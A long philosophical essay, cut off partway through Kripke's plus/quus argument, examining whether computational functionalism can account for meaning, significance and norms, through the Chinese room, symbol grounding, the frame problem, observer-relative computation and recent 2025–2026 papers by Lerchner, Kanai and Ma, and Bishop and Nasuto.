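# Can computational functionalism explain meaning and normativity?

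## What is the problem of meaning for computational theories of mind?

Computational functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that the computation a system performs fixes which mental states it has, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a brain and a silicon chip would have the same thoughts if they carried out the same computation. The view developed alongside the digital computer, and much work in cognitive science and artificial intelligence assumes it or a weaker version of it, but it has never won general agreement. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness, describes it as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted, and presents it alongside theories on which the organisation of a living organism is what matters.

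The problem of meaning is a family of objections to computational functionalism. People's thoughts are about things, and things matter to people. Computers handle symbols by their shape, and critics doubt that any amount of this could produce either feature. One line of critics, from the philosopher Hans Jonas through the biologist Francisco Varela to the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, also claims that meaning begins with living things, which must keep producing themselves or die. Their school, enactivism, explains mind by the self-producing organisation and activity of living bodies. The strength of the critics' case depends on what exactly they say computation fails to explain, and they have meant several different things by "meaning".

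### Computation, and why the material drops out

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) describes a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is like a game, defined by its tokens, its starting position and the moves that the rules allow from each position. Nothing outside the game, such as the weather or the price of the pieces, may affect which moves are legal. There are no borderline positions, and a player can check any proposed move in a finite number of steps. A computer is a physical device that makes the moves by itself.

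Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, which is played on a board with 33 holes. A player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole, removes the peg jumped over, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. The game can also be played with marbles or, more surprisingly, with two baskets and 33 dominoes. Each domino carries a letter and a numeral naming one hole on the board. Dominoes in the "start" basket stand for holes with pegs, and dominoes in the "finish" basket stand for empty holes. A move takes three dominoes whose holes are adjacent in a row on the board and switches each to the opposite basket, provided that the middle one and one of its neighbours are in the start basket and the other neighbour is not. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the outset is the same move as jumping the peg at D2 over the peg at D3 into the empty hole at D4. Every position in one game has exactly one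 counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and so do the routes from position to position. Haugeland calls such systems formally equivalent.

The same state or process can occur in very different materials, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam made this idea central to the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. Pain seems to occur in both mammals and octopuses, whose nervous systems have little in common, so pain is unlikely to be a particular chemical state. Many philosophers therefore adopted functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles rather than by the material that plays those roles. Computational functionalists add that these roles are computational. They can also appeal to Alan Turing's theorem that some machines are universal,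 meaning that with the right program and enough memory they can imitate any other machine of the kind he described. If thinking is computing, an ordinary computer could in principle think.

The meaning of the tokens plays no part in any of this. Yet rules that depend only on the tokens' shape, or syntax, can still give results that fit their meaning, or semantics. For example, the rules of formal logic produce only true sentences from true sentences, even when someone follows them blindly. A machine could therefore reason soundly without using the meaning of anything. Haugeland takes this to be the basic inspiration of cognitive science, but it also gives rise to the problem of meaning.

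### Content, significance and four kinds of norm

A road sign that warns of a steep hill has content, because it is about the hill and can be correct or incorrect. It is incorrect if the road is flat. But nothing has significance for the sign. Here, something has significance for a system if it matters to that system by being better or worse for it. Drought is bad for a plant, for example, though a plant has nothing we would ordinarily call thoughts. Vincent Müller says in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015) that plants and protozoa have goals, and therefore norms, but no semantics. Content and significance therefore seem able to occur without each other.

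The sign also gets its content from the people who put it up and read it. Philosophers call such meaning derived, and they call meaning that a state has by itself original. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, attributes to John Searle a version of this distinction in which a person's belief is about rain however anyone uses or interprets it, whereas the written word "rain" depends on its users for its meaning. Thompson reports that Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction, denying that any state has its meaning intrinsically. On Dennett's view, ascribing beliefs is a stance that an interpreter takes towards a system because the stance reveals real patterns in what the system does.

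A norm is a standard by which a state or an act can be correct or incorrect, or better or worse. There are at least four kinds, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a hiker mistakes a poisonous berry for a bilberry and eats it. Her belief about the berry is false, so she has failed by the standard of correct representation. Her liver does not clear a toxin that livers normally clear, so it has failed by the standard of proper function, because it has not done what it is for. The toxin harms her, so the outcome is bad by the standard of what is good for a being. A friend had warned her, so she also had a reason not to eat the berry, and reasons for action are norms too. None of these verdicts entails the others. She could have known what the berry was and still eaten it, her liver could work properly while she starved, and an honest but mistaken warning would have given her a reason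 not to eat a harmless berry.

Computational functionalists and their life-based critics disagree mainly about what is good for a being. The critics hold that every living thing has something that is good or bad for it, but they deny that anything is good or bad for a system merely because of the computation it performs. The dispute also involves correct representation, because most of the classic objections began with content and some enactivists hope to explain content in terms of what is good for an organism. Both camps use the concept of proper function. Reasons for action, the considerations that a person can weigh and answer for, are mostly less central to the dispute, but a theory of norms that left them out would miss a large part of human life.

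Norms are intrinsic when they arise from what a system is, and not from a designer, a user or an observer. When a chess program loses, it has done badly by a standard that chess players set. The critics ask whether any standard applies to the program because of what the program itself is.

### The Chinese room

The best-known objection is a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle used it against a claim he called "strong AI", that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but when asked, people answer that he didn't. Schank's program gave the same answer, using stored information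 about what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle then imagines himself locked in a room, with no knowledge of Chinese, handling batches of Chinese writing by following rules in English that identify the characters only by shape. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another contains questions about it, and the characters he passes out are answers. He becomes so practised that his answers match those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does in running the program, Searle concludes that the computer does not understand Chinese either, and that no program is enough by itself for understanding. In his view, any meaning the symbols have is in the minds of the programmers and users, so it is derived in the sense described above.

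Defenders of strong AI at Berkeley objected that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but would understand no more than before. Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, since it also processes information under some description.

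The memorising move fails as a proof, as Müller notes many people have pointed out. Haugeland's account of computers explains why. A single physical object can be several machines at once, at different levels of description, and what is true of one need not be true of another. A laptop running a chess program both shuffles bits and plays chess. Likewise, when a man runs a Chinese-speaking program in his head, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese leaves open whether the second system, the one he is running, understands it. Searle anticipated this objection. He replied that the supposed Chinese subsystem has only information about which squiggle follows which, while the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and that insisting that both understand begs the question. He is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands,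 since it only blocks his inference. On Müller's reading, the remaining task is to explain how a system can understand when the component that handles its symbols does not.

Others, at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causes and effects in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to something by standing in the right causal relation to it. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and all he receives is more Chinese. He also observed that the reply concedes that cognition is more than formal symbol manipulation, because it adds causal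 relations with the outside world.

The second observation seems to me the better one by some distance, or rather it would to most functionalists who have thought about reference.

If reference depends on causal relations, the symbols can refer whether or not the man in the robot's head knows about those relations. Nobody expects a neuron to know what its signals are about. The robot reply is therefore a good reply about content, but it means that the program alone no longer fixes what the symbols mean. A functionalist can accept this by counting a state's links to the world as part of its causal role.

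Searle held that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that an artefact with the same powers would understand too. He thought a computer simulation of understanding doesn't understand, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. The comparison settles little, because some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A simulated addition adds, for example, and playing peg solitaire with dominoes is still playing peg solitaire. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like these cases or more like rain.

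### Symbol grounding

Ten years later, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) turned the objection into a question for people who build models. He defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes that are combined into strings by explicit rules based only on those shapes. It must also be possible to interpret the system as a whole systematically. Harnad asked how that interpretation could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

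Harnad compared a purely symbolic mind to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more characters. He thought this was impossible. Learning Chinese as a second language this way seemed to him difficult but perhaps possible, since codebreakers do something similar by relying on a language they already know. He was also not satisfied with the standard answer that the symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way", because finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

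Harnad's proposal starts with the senses. Seeing horses leaves an observer with internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, which the observer can use to tell two views apart and judge how alike they are. Because the shapes of different kinds of animal blend into one another, recognising a horse as a horse also requires a detector, mostly learned, that filters the copies for features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" names the category this detector picks out, and other words can then get their meaning from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these detectors.

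The computationalist's best reply is to explain computation and meaning separately. Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, points out that a computer doesn't need semantics to be a computer. Brains may well compute, and something further, such as the biological function of their states, may give those states content. The roboticist Luc Steels went further in 2008 and declared the problem solved, citing robots that moved about without human control and used symbols to communicate about their surroundings. Müller asks for whom the robots' communication was a success, since the experimenters defined what counted as success.

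Müller makes the same point against Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wanted an artificial agent to acquire meanings without any built-in or imported semantic resources. Their example was a simple device that follows walls. Müller argues that if the device has no goals, it is not trying to do anything and nothing it does counts as success, so it is hard to see how it differs from a sunflower turning to the light. If it does have goals, it had a standard of success before it had meanings, and the question of how its states get their content becomes a question of how anything comes to matter to it.

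### Relevance, and not giving a damn

The frame problem raises the same difficulty for reasoning. The name comes from a technical problem in logic-based AI, which is how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a wall changes its colour but doesn't move the sofa, and a program that reasons by logic needs some way to establish that the sofa hasn't moved. Philosophers borrowed the name, somewhat misleadingly in Miłkowski's view, for the wider problem of how a system determines which of the countless things it could consider are relevant.

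Haugeland shows how fast the number of possibilities grows even in chess. A player typically has 30 to 35 legal moves. Looking five full moves ahead means considering about 10¹⁵ combinations, and a forty-move game has about 10¹²⁰. Considering only three relevant moves at each turn would cut the five-move search to 59,049 combinations. But any method of narrowing the choice could miss a brilliant move, because such moves sometimes look pointless. Programs therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work.

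In chess, a move is relevant if it bears on winning, but daily life has no such fixed goal. A ringing telephone is relevant to somebody waiting for a diagnosis and a nuisance to somebody asleep, so relevance seems to presuppose that something already matters. The best computational reply is that people also misjudge relevance, and that a system can learn from experience what tends to bear on a given goal without reviewing everything it ignores. This is a convincing answer to the practical problem, but it takes the goal as given and so doesn't answer the critics' question of where the goal comes from.

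Haugeland himself came to complain that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* set out his reasoning. Some stories make sense only to someone who can feel shame, guilt or embarrassment, and who therefore has a self that events can diminish or enlarge. Translating an embarrassing anecdote into German, for example, requires grasping that it is embarrassing. Computers have no such self, so they will not understand such stories.

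Froese's formulation of the problem covers all these complaints. He asks how things can be meaningful for a system from its own perspective, and not only from an observer's. When one physical system causes a difference in another, an observer may call that difference information, but it does not follow that the difference matters to the system in which it occurs.

On this formulation, solving the problem of content would not be enough. Even if a freezer alarm's internal state were about the temperature in its own right, not just because the manufacturer designed it that way, and were mistaken when ice covered the sensor, it would not matter to the alarm whether the food thawed. Adding a state with the content "thawing is bad for me" would not help, because that state would be false if nothing is bad for the alarm.

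A functionalist can answer that mattering is also functional, and that things matter to a system if it ranks outcomes, learns from them and organises its behaviour around them. This may be right. The freezer alarm example shows only that a theory of content does not by itself explain significance, and it does not rule out a computational theory of both. But such a theory has to explain why a ranking that a designer installed is the system's own, which is the question Müller put to Steels.

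### What performance can and cannot settle

Haugeland distinguished two kinds of objection to the computational programme. A "poor substitute" objection is that machines will not even act as if they understood. A "hollow shell" objection is that machines would not understand however well they acted, because they lack some further ingredient. The first is like claiming that no one can make a drink from coal tar that tastes like wine, and the second is like claiming that no such drink would be wine, whatever it tasted like.

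Several critics predicted limits on what computers could do. Hubert Dreyfus, in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, argued that computers did well at abstract logic but badly at using language and at capacities we share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Miłkowski lists winning at chess, high-quality machine translation and speech recognition as other tasks that sceptics thought computers could not do. Harnad suspected that the lack of grounding might explain why symbolic AI had achieved so little on a human scale. The frame problem implied that computers would struggle with common sense, and Haugeland's anecdote implied that they would translate badly.

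These forecasts have fared badly as claims about computers in general. Language models in 2026 converse on open topics, translate jokes and awkward moments, and answer questions like Schank's about stories without a hand-written restaurant script. Agents built on them carry out long programming tasks and decide for themselves which files and facts are relevant. They still make mistakes, and an agent may overlook a limit that a person would have taken for granted, so it is too early to say that the problem of selecting what is relevant is solved. But the critics predicted much worse than occasional failure. Dreyfus's defenders can fairly reply that the systems that succeeded are neural networks that learned from examples, while his main target was programs built from explicit rules. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems because, he argued, their patterns do not combine by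 a formal syntax. So the forecasts may hold for the programs of the 1970s, but they do not hold for computation as such, because the networks run on digital computers.

Fluent output from a language model does not count against Searle's Chinese room argument, because he stipulated at the outset that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's. Harnad's dictionary is a harder case. A model that learns only from text is about as near as anyone has come to learning a first language from a dictionary, and it learns to use the language very well, which Harnad's discussion would hardly lead one to expect. Its fluency does not settle whether the words mean anything to the model. Haugeland's complaint likewise survives only as a claim about understanding, not about performance. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies it to large language models and treats care and the capacity to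 take responsibility as conditions for any understanding at all, so on this reading a flawless German translation is no counterexample. Froese's formulation is also unaffected, since it concerns the system's perspective and not its output.

Some critics object that computation cannot produce meaning, however well a machine performs. No performance could refute this objection, but it may still be correct, just as one can coherently hold that wine must come from grapes, however a drink tastes. When machines failed at ordinary conversation, critics could cite the failures as a symptom of a missing ingredient. Now that machines mostly converse well, critics have to explain what the ingredient is and why computation cannot supply it. This success doesn't prove that computation is enough for meaning either, because the objection is compatible with any performance.

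### The case for computation

According to Haugeland, computationalism won followers because it resolved three old difficulties at once, and no rival had offered a mechanism for thought that did so. First, Descartes had not made clear how thoughts could move bodies without breaking the laws of physics. A chess computer's decisions move a printer without raising that worry. Second, explanations of reasoning tended to posit a little person in the head who understood the thoughts and applied the rules to them, but a computer follows rules with nobody inside. Third, behaviourists complained that one can always invent beliefs and desires to fit whatever a creature does. For a given machine on a given occasion, though, there seems to be a definite answer about which steps it went through.

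Facts about a computer can constrain what its symbols mean, even when that meaning is derived from an interpreter. Haugeland imagines a device that prints rows of digits and arithmetical signs that look like gibberish. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen symbols among themselves, and almost all of them produce nonsense or falsehoods, but he gives one under which every line is a true equation. Such an interpretation is a discovery, and it lets one predict what the device will print next. This is still not original meaning, because the device would run just the same if nobody made the discovery.

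Miłkowski's survey is the broadest defence of computationalism. He works through more than a dozen objections and finds that most of them misrepresent the view. To the objection that brains do not crunch numbers, he replies that computers also control missiles and printers. Brains may have no software, but neither do some computers, such as a single logic gate. People are organisms, but engineers can build computers out of DNA. He also points out that there are analogue computers and models of computation that include real time. Some critics argue that people do something computers never will, so computationalism is false. Miłkowski answers that the claim about computers needs proof and has repeatedly turned out to be untrue. Common sense was the only ability he thought computers might plausibly never have, and he noted that they were acquiring more and more of it.

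Miłkowski's conclusion is weaker than computational functionalism. He argues that the brain is an information-processing mechanism and that information processing is necessary for cognition, whereas a computational functionalist holds that the right computation is sufficient. He grants that cognitive systems are more than computers, and that a theory of representation needs notions, such as biological function, that the theory of computation does not contain. One can therefore accept nearly everything in the survey and still agree with Jonas and Froese that meaning comes from life, as long as one accepts that living things also compute. Searle's later objection that a physical system computes only relative to an observer's interpretation would also undermine Miłkowski's weaker claim, since a brain's thoughts could hardly depend on how someone else describes it.

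## Is it a fact about a system which computation it performs?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really does run its program, but by 1992 he had dropped that assumption. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, summarise his later claim as the thesis that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. The same physical states can be read as symbols in several incompatible ways, and physics does not determine which reading is correct.

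If a machine performed a given computation only because somebody interpreted its states in a certain way, that would be a more serious problem for computational functionalism than the Chinese room. The computation could not explain how the machine, or a brain, comes to have a perspective of its own, because the interpreter must already have one. Most recent papers on this question are about consciousness, but their arguments about computation apply equally to meaning.

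### One gate, two functions

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) take their simplest example from a 2013 paper they wrote with Spencer and others. It is a logic gate with two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
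| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means 1, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is. Nothing in the gate favours either reading. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the function of any logical system depends partly on the mapping an observer uses. They grant that a larger circuit allows fewer consistent readings, but hold that the observer always has to choose a mapping.

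The example is sound, but the gate's physical behaviour still limits which functions it can be said to compute. If an observer may choose separately for each of the three wires which voltage counts as 1, there are eight possible labellings, and each makes the gate compute a different function. There are 16 possible functions of two inputs, so the other eight are ruled out. For example, no labelling makes the gate compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the inputs differ. This is because exactly one combination of inputs leads to a different output voltage from the other three, and relabelling the voltages cannot change that.

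### Rocks, walls and pixies

If Putnam was right, far less than this is fixed about which computation a system performs. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

An automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun is in four slightly different physical states at four successive moments, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. Afterwards, one can pair A with "the first state or the third" and B with "the second or the fourth". Under this pairing, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. With more moments and a different pairing, one could match the rock to a run of a far more complicated program.

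Putnam concluded that having a certain functional organisation would mean only behaving as if one had it. Functionalism would then imply behaviourism, the doctrine functionalists had hoped to replace. Bishop and Nasuto note that this conclusion was ironic, since Putnam was one of functionalism's founders.

Searle's version replaces the rock with the wall behind him. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought this would not help, because calling anything a symbol already involves interpreting it.

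Bishop turned Putnam's result into a reductio, which he named "Dancing with Pixies". If running the right program is enough for consciousness, and any physical system runs any program for a while under some mapping, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy can be conscious. Bishop finds this absurd, so he rejects the claim that running a program is enough. The same reasoning applies to understanding. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, a rock could understand it for a few seconds. But the argument depends on both assumptions, so one could instead deny that a mapping like Putnam's is enough for a system to run a program.

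### What it takes to run a program

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in the 1990s that a program determines what a machine would do next from every state and for every input, including the ones that never come up. Putnam's rock had to match the automaton only on the one occasion that occurred. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) builds Chalmers's point into its definition of implementation, which requires the correspondence to hold across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined. The rock fails this condition because, if a cloud had passed over it after the second moment, it would have entered a fifth state, to which Putnam's scheme assigns no letter. A push-button light switch meets the condition because pressing it at any time would change its state.

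Chalmers saw that this was not quite enough. A rock with a clock inside would pass through distinct states in a reliable order even if somebody disturbed it, so a clever pairing could still match its states to a program's. He therefore required the states to have parts. If a program keeps three numbers in memory, the machine must have three separate parts that affect one another as the program prescribes.

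One objection to this reply is that it makes the mind depend on things that never happen. If we cut every circuit that a computer will not use during a particular run, nothing that happens in the run changes, but the machine no longer meets Chalmers's condition. Would an experience vanish as a result? *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, includes the objection that computation depends on such counterfactuals and consciousness does not. This objection has much less force against a theory of meaning, because knowing what "hamburger" means is partly being able to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Someone who could answer only the one question she happened to be asked would not understand the word.

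So the counterfactual condition answers the objections based on the rock and the wall, and Bishop's reductio as far as it relies on them. But it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because both readings hold for every possible input.

Mechanistic accounts of computation handle this problem better. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states by a rule that depends on differences between the states and not on the material. Ma and Kanai explain that although the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, the grouping of voltages into digits is not, because it depends on which voltages the mechanism responds to in the same way. If the next gate responds in the same way to 4.8 and 5 volts, these are the same digit, whatever anyone calls it. The gate in the example therefore seems to perform a single operation, which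 an observer can describe as AND or as OR.

Miłkowski's version, in his 2013 book *Explaining the Computational Mind*, also appeals to evolution. As Bishop and Nasuto describe it, a computational description applies to an evolved mechanism because of what the mechanism does for the organism's survival, so no engineer or interpreter has to supply one. They also discuss David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that a model explains a mechanism only if the model's parts correspond to the mechanism's parts and their causal relations.

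Bishop and Nasuto answer that all this improves our descriptions of a system without making them facts about the system itself. They say natural selection may explain why a nerve cell fires only when two others fire, but it doesn't determine whether the cell computes AND or OR. Somebody still has to decide which states to distinguish and what counts as input and output. They are right about AND and OR, but a mechanist can reply that the choice between the names makes no difference to evolution, because the cell contributes the same thing to the animal under both.

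### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026) steps back from these disputes in *The Abstraction Fallacy* to ask where the symbols come from. The paper begins with the usual definition of implementation. The laws of physics take a machine from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p′*, and the rules of a program lead from one abstract state, *A*, to another, *A′*. The machine implements the program if some mapping *f* gives *f(p) = A* and *f(p′) = A′*. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind but writes in his own name, objects that functionalists treat the abstract states as though they were independent of anything physical.

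In Lerchner's view, an abstract state is a concept, such as red, and a concept is a physiological state of some creature. The creature has met many red things and extracted what they have in common, which takes energy and requires the experience of red. An algorithm that sorts data into clusters can find the centre of a cluster, but for him this is only an address in a mathematical space. He concludes that the abstract states and the mapping exist outside the machine, in somebody's mind. He calls this person the mapmaker, because "observer" suggests someone who merely looks on.

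Lerchner accepts that circuits fall into distinct states by themselves, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts. He calls this discretisation. He uses "alphabetisation" for treating a range of voltages as one symbol from a finite set, which he thinks only a mapmaker can do. Within such a range, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, for instance, is a real physical event but not an event in the computation.

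This leads Lerchner to reverse the functionalist order of explanation. Functionalists suppose that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. Lerchner holds that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. On his view, explaining a mind by computation therefore means explaining it by something a mind has made. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating a computational description of a machine as a process in the machine itself.

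His argument against Piccinini uses the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one interpretation the series represents a melody, under another the same melody backwards, and under a third a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these interpretations.

Lerchner also applies the argument to robots. A sensor turns heat into a continuous voltage, and a converter that somebody has calibrated turns the voltage into a whole number. The controller calculates with these numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The controller handles only symbols, much as the man inside Searle's robot received only more Chinese symbols. Lerchner accepts that sensors and limbs can link symbols to things in the world, and that this solves the reference part of Harnad's grounding problem. But he denies that this makes the symbols meaningful to the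 robot, just as connecting a weather model to live instruments does not turn it into the atmosphere. He calls the belief that such links could produce an experiencing subject the transduction fallacy.

Most of this depends on the claim that abstract states are concepts, and a functionalist has no reason to accept that claim. In Haugeland's domino version of peg solitaire, the moves that lead to and from a position determine which position it is, and nobody needs to have a concept of it. If abstract states are places in a pattern of this kind, the mapping can hold without anyone knowing about it.

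The voltage example also supports Lerchner less than he thinks. In a working digital circuit, the change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation because the next gate responds to both voltages in the same way. Engineers chose the threshold, but the gate continues to respond this way without their involvement. Lerchner himself says that an organism's metabolism sorts its continuous surroundings into discrete states without any inner reader. If a physical process can do this in an organism, he needs a further reason to deny that it can happen in a chip.

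Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But one could say the same of a nerve cell, which fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that a creature's experience consists of its physiology and so shares that physiology's causal power. This may be true, but it is a substantial claim about consciousness, and he had hoped to refute computational functionalism without a full theory of consciousness. He also says that his argument does not confine consciousness to living things. It requires the right physical constitution, but his analysis of computation does not specify what that is.

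### Structure without labels

The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and the philosopher Shuqin Ma accept that labels depend on observers but argue that computation does not consist of labels. Calling a transistor's voltage "1" is a convention, and so to some extent is the threshold that separates high from low. But once the threshold is set, it is a fact about the circuit whether the voltage opens a gate, stores a memory or changes what the circuit does later.

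Ma and Kanai's intrinsic computational functionalism sets two conditions that a computational property must meet to be relevant to consciousness. First, renaming the system's variables must not change the property, just as swapping a graph's axes does not change the angles of a triangle drawn on it. Second, the property must belong to a system whose parts constrain one another, and it must show up in how the system responds to interference with those parts.

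Kanai and Ma's example of a system that passes is a Hopfield network, a small network of simple units that stores patterns and settles into the nearest one. If a unit is nudged slightly, the network returns to the same pattern, but a large enough nudge sends it to a different one. A table listing the right output for every input could reproduce the network's behaviour, but it would fail the test because its entries do not affect one another, so changing one does not have the same knock-on effects. Kanai and Ma's earlier theory defined a system's states only by its inputs and outputs, so it did not distinguish the network from the table. They now treat that as a shortcoming and include the internal mechanism.

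Lerchner would say that choosing which variables to interfere with is itself mapmaking. Ma and Kanai's best point is that this choice, unlike a choice of labels, can lead to false predictions. If a researcher divides a brain into the wrong units, her predictions about what happens when she stimulates one of them will fail. Calling a high voltage "0" leads to no false prediction about the circuit. The melody example only changes the labels, so it does not show that every way of dividing up a mechanism is equally good.

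The AND/OR gate has the same limitation, since both readings separate the same two voltages. A harder example, of a kind familiar in the literature on computation, is a device with three stable voltages (low, middle and high). Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and middle in every other case. If an observer counts middle as low, the output is high only when both inputs are, so the device computes AND. If she counts middle as high, it computes OR. High means 1 in both readings, so they differ in how they group the voltages and not just in how they name them.

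Ma and Kanai handle such cases by using the system's behaviour to choose the level of detail. One measure they mention is effective information, which is roughly how much we can learn about what a system does next from the state someone puts it in. In a simple version that tries every combination of inputs equally often, the three-level description of this device scores about 0.99 bits, and the AND and OR descriptions score about 0.81 bits each. The three-level description is therefore the best by this measure, and the AND and OR descriptions are accurate but incomplete versions of it.

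But someone had to choose the measure, and Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different measures can select different levels in the same system. They also acknowledge that their theory does not specify where a system begins and ends. The system's behaviour determines the rest only after a researcher has chosen the boundary, the variables and the permitted interventions. This is harmless in most of science, but it matters more when the question is whose perspective something is, because a calculator is a system, and so is the calculator together with its user. The life-based critics have an advantage here, because a living cell makes its own membrane, while a researcher has to decide where a circuit ends.

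Bishop and Nasuto raise a different objection. Two different machines can run the same computation only if the computation is a type to which both belong. Types are abstract, they say, so somebody has to determine which machines belong to a type. In their view, the same is true of Kanai's "right causal organisation", which is also a type.

This argument proves too much, because it would also apply to types such as hearts and things with a mass of two kilograms. People decide which types are worth naming, but it does not follow that they decide which things belong to them. Bishop and Nasuto themselves propose that minds require a metabolism whose parts produce and maintain one another, and they insist that this is a physical property that can be studied empirically. Bacteria and whales share it despite their different chemistry and anatomy. If belonging to a type always depended on a mapmaker,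 being alive would too.

### What the structure leaves open

Bishop and Nasuto concede that causal organisation does not depend on an observer. Voltages affect other voltages however anyone describes them. So the gate example is a problem only for the description of the causal structure, and computational functionalists can defend their view by identifying computation with the structure itself. They would then have to accept that there is often no fact about whether a circuit computes AND or OR, but this seems a minor drawback.

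It is much less clear that such structure is enough to give a system's states content. Nothing inside Lerchner's device makes its voltages about Beethoven rather than share prices. In a similar case from Bishop and Nasuto, a chess program controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. The program can go through the same steps as in a game against an opponent, but no pieces move and nobody loses. Causal links to a chessboard or a stock exchange might settle what the states are about. Ma and Kanai leave room for this, since such links exist whether or not anyone describes them. But then content depends on more than the computation inside the system, as the robot reply to Searle already implied.

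Significance is even further from being explained. Bishop and Nasuto's strongest reply to Kanai is that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one of them has anything at stake. This reply does not depend on whether computation is observer-relative. But it does not show that metabolism is what gives a system a stake, and a functionalist can answer that having a stake is itself a matter of causal organisation. Ma and Kanai present their two conditions as necessary, not sufficient.

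Their Hopfield network shows how much is still unexplained. When it starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it settles into the intact one, which engineers call error correction. The strengths of the connections determine where the network settles, independently of any observer, but they do not make the damaged copy an error. If the engineers had stored the damaged pattern instead, the network would have "corrected" the intact one to match it and worked just as well.

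## What could make a computational state mistaken?

A network that settles into a pattern can be in error only if something determines which pattern is right. A pocket calculator is a simpler case. If it shows 115 for 68 + 57, people say it has gone wrong, and the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes this true. He raised the question about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and then used it to argue against functionalism.

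### Plus and quus

Kripke defined a function, "quus", that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Suppose that a calculator has only ever received numbers from 0 to 56. Even if its users have tried all 3,249 ordered pairs of these numbers, every answer fits quus as well as plus. Now somebody enters 68 + 57. The answer 125 is correct if the calculator computes plus, but a malfunction if it computes quus, which requires 5, and nothing in the calculator's record favours either interpretation. Trying larger numbers only postpones the difficulty, since any finite record also fits some function that differs from plus on inputs not yet tried.

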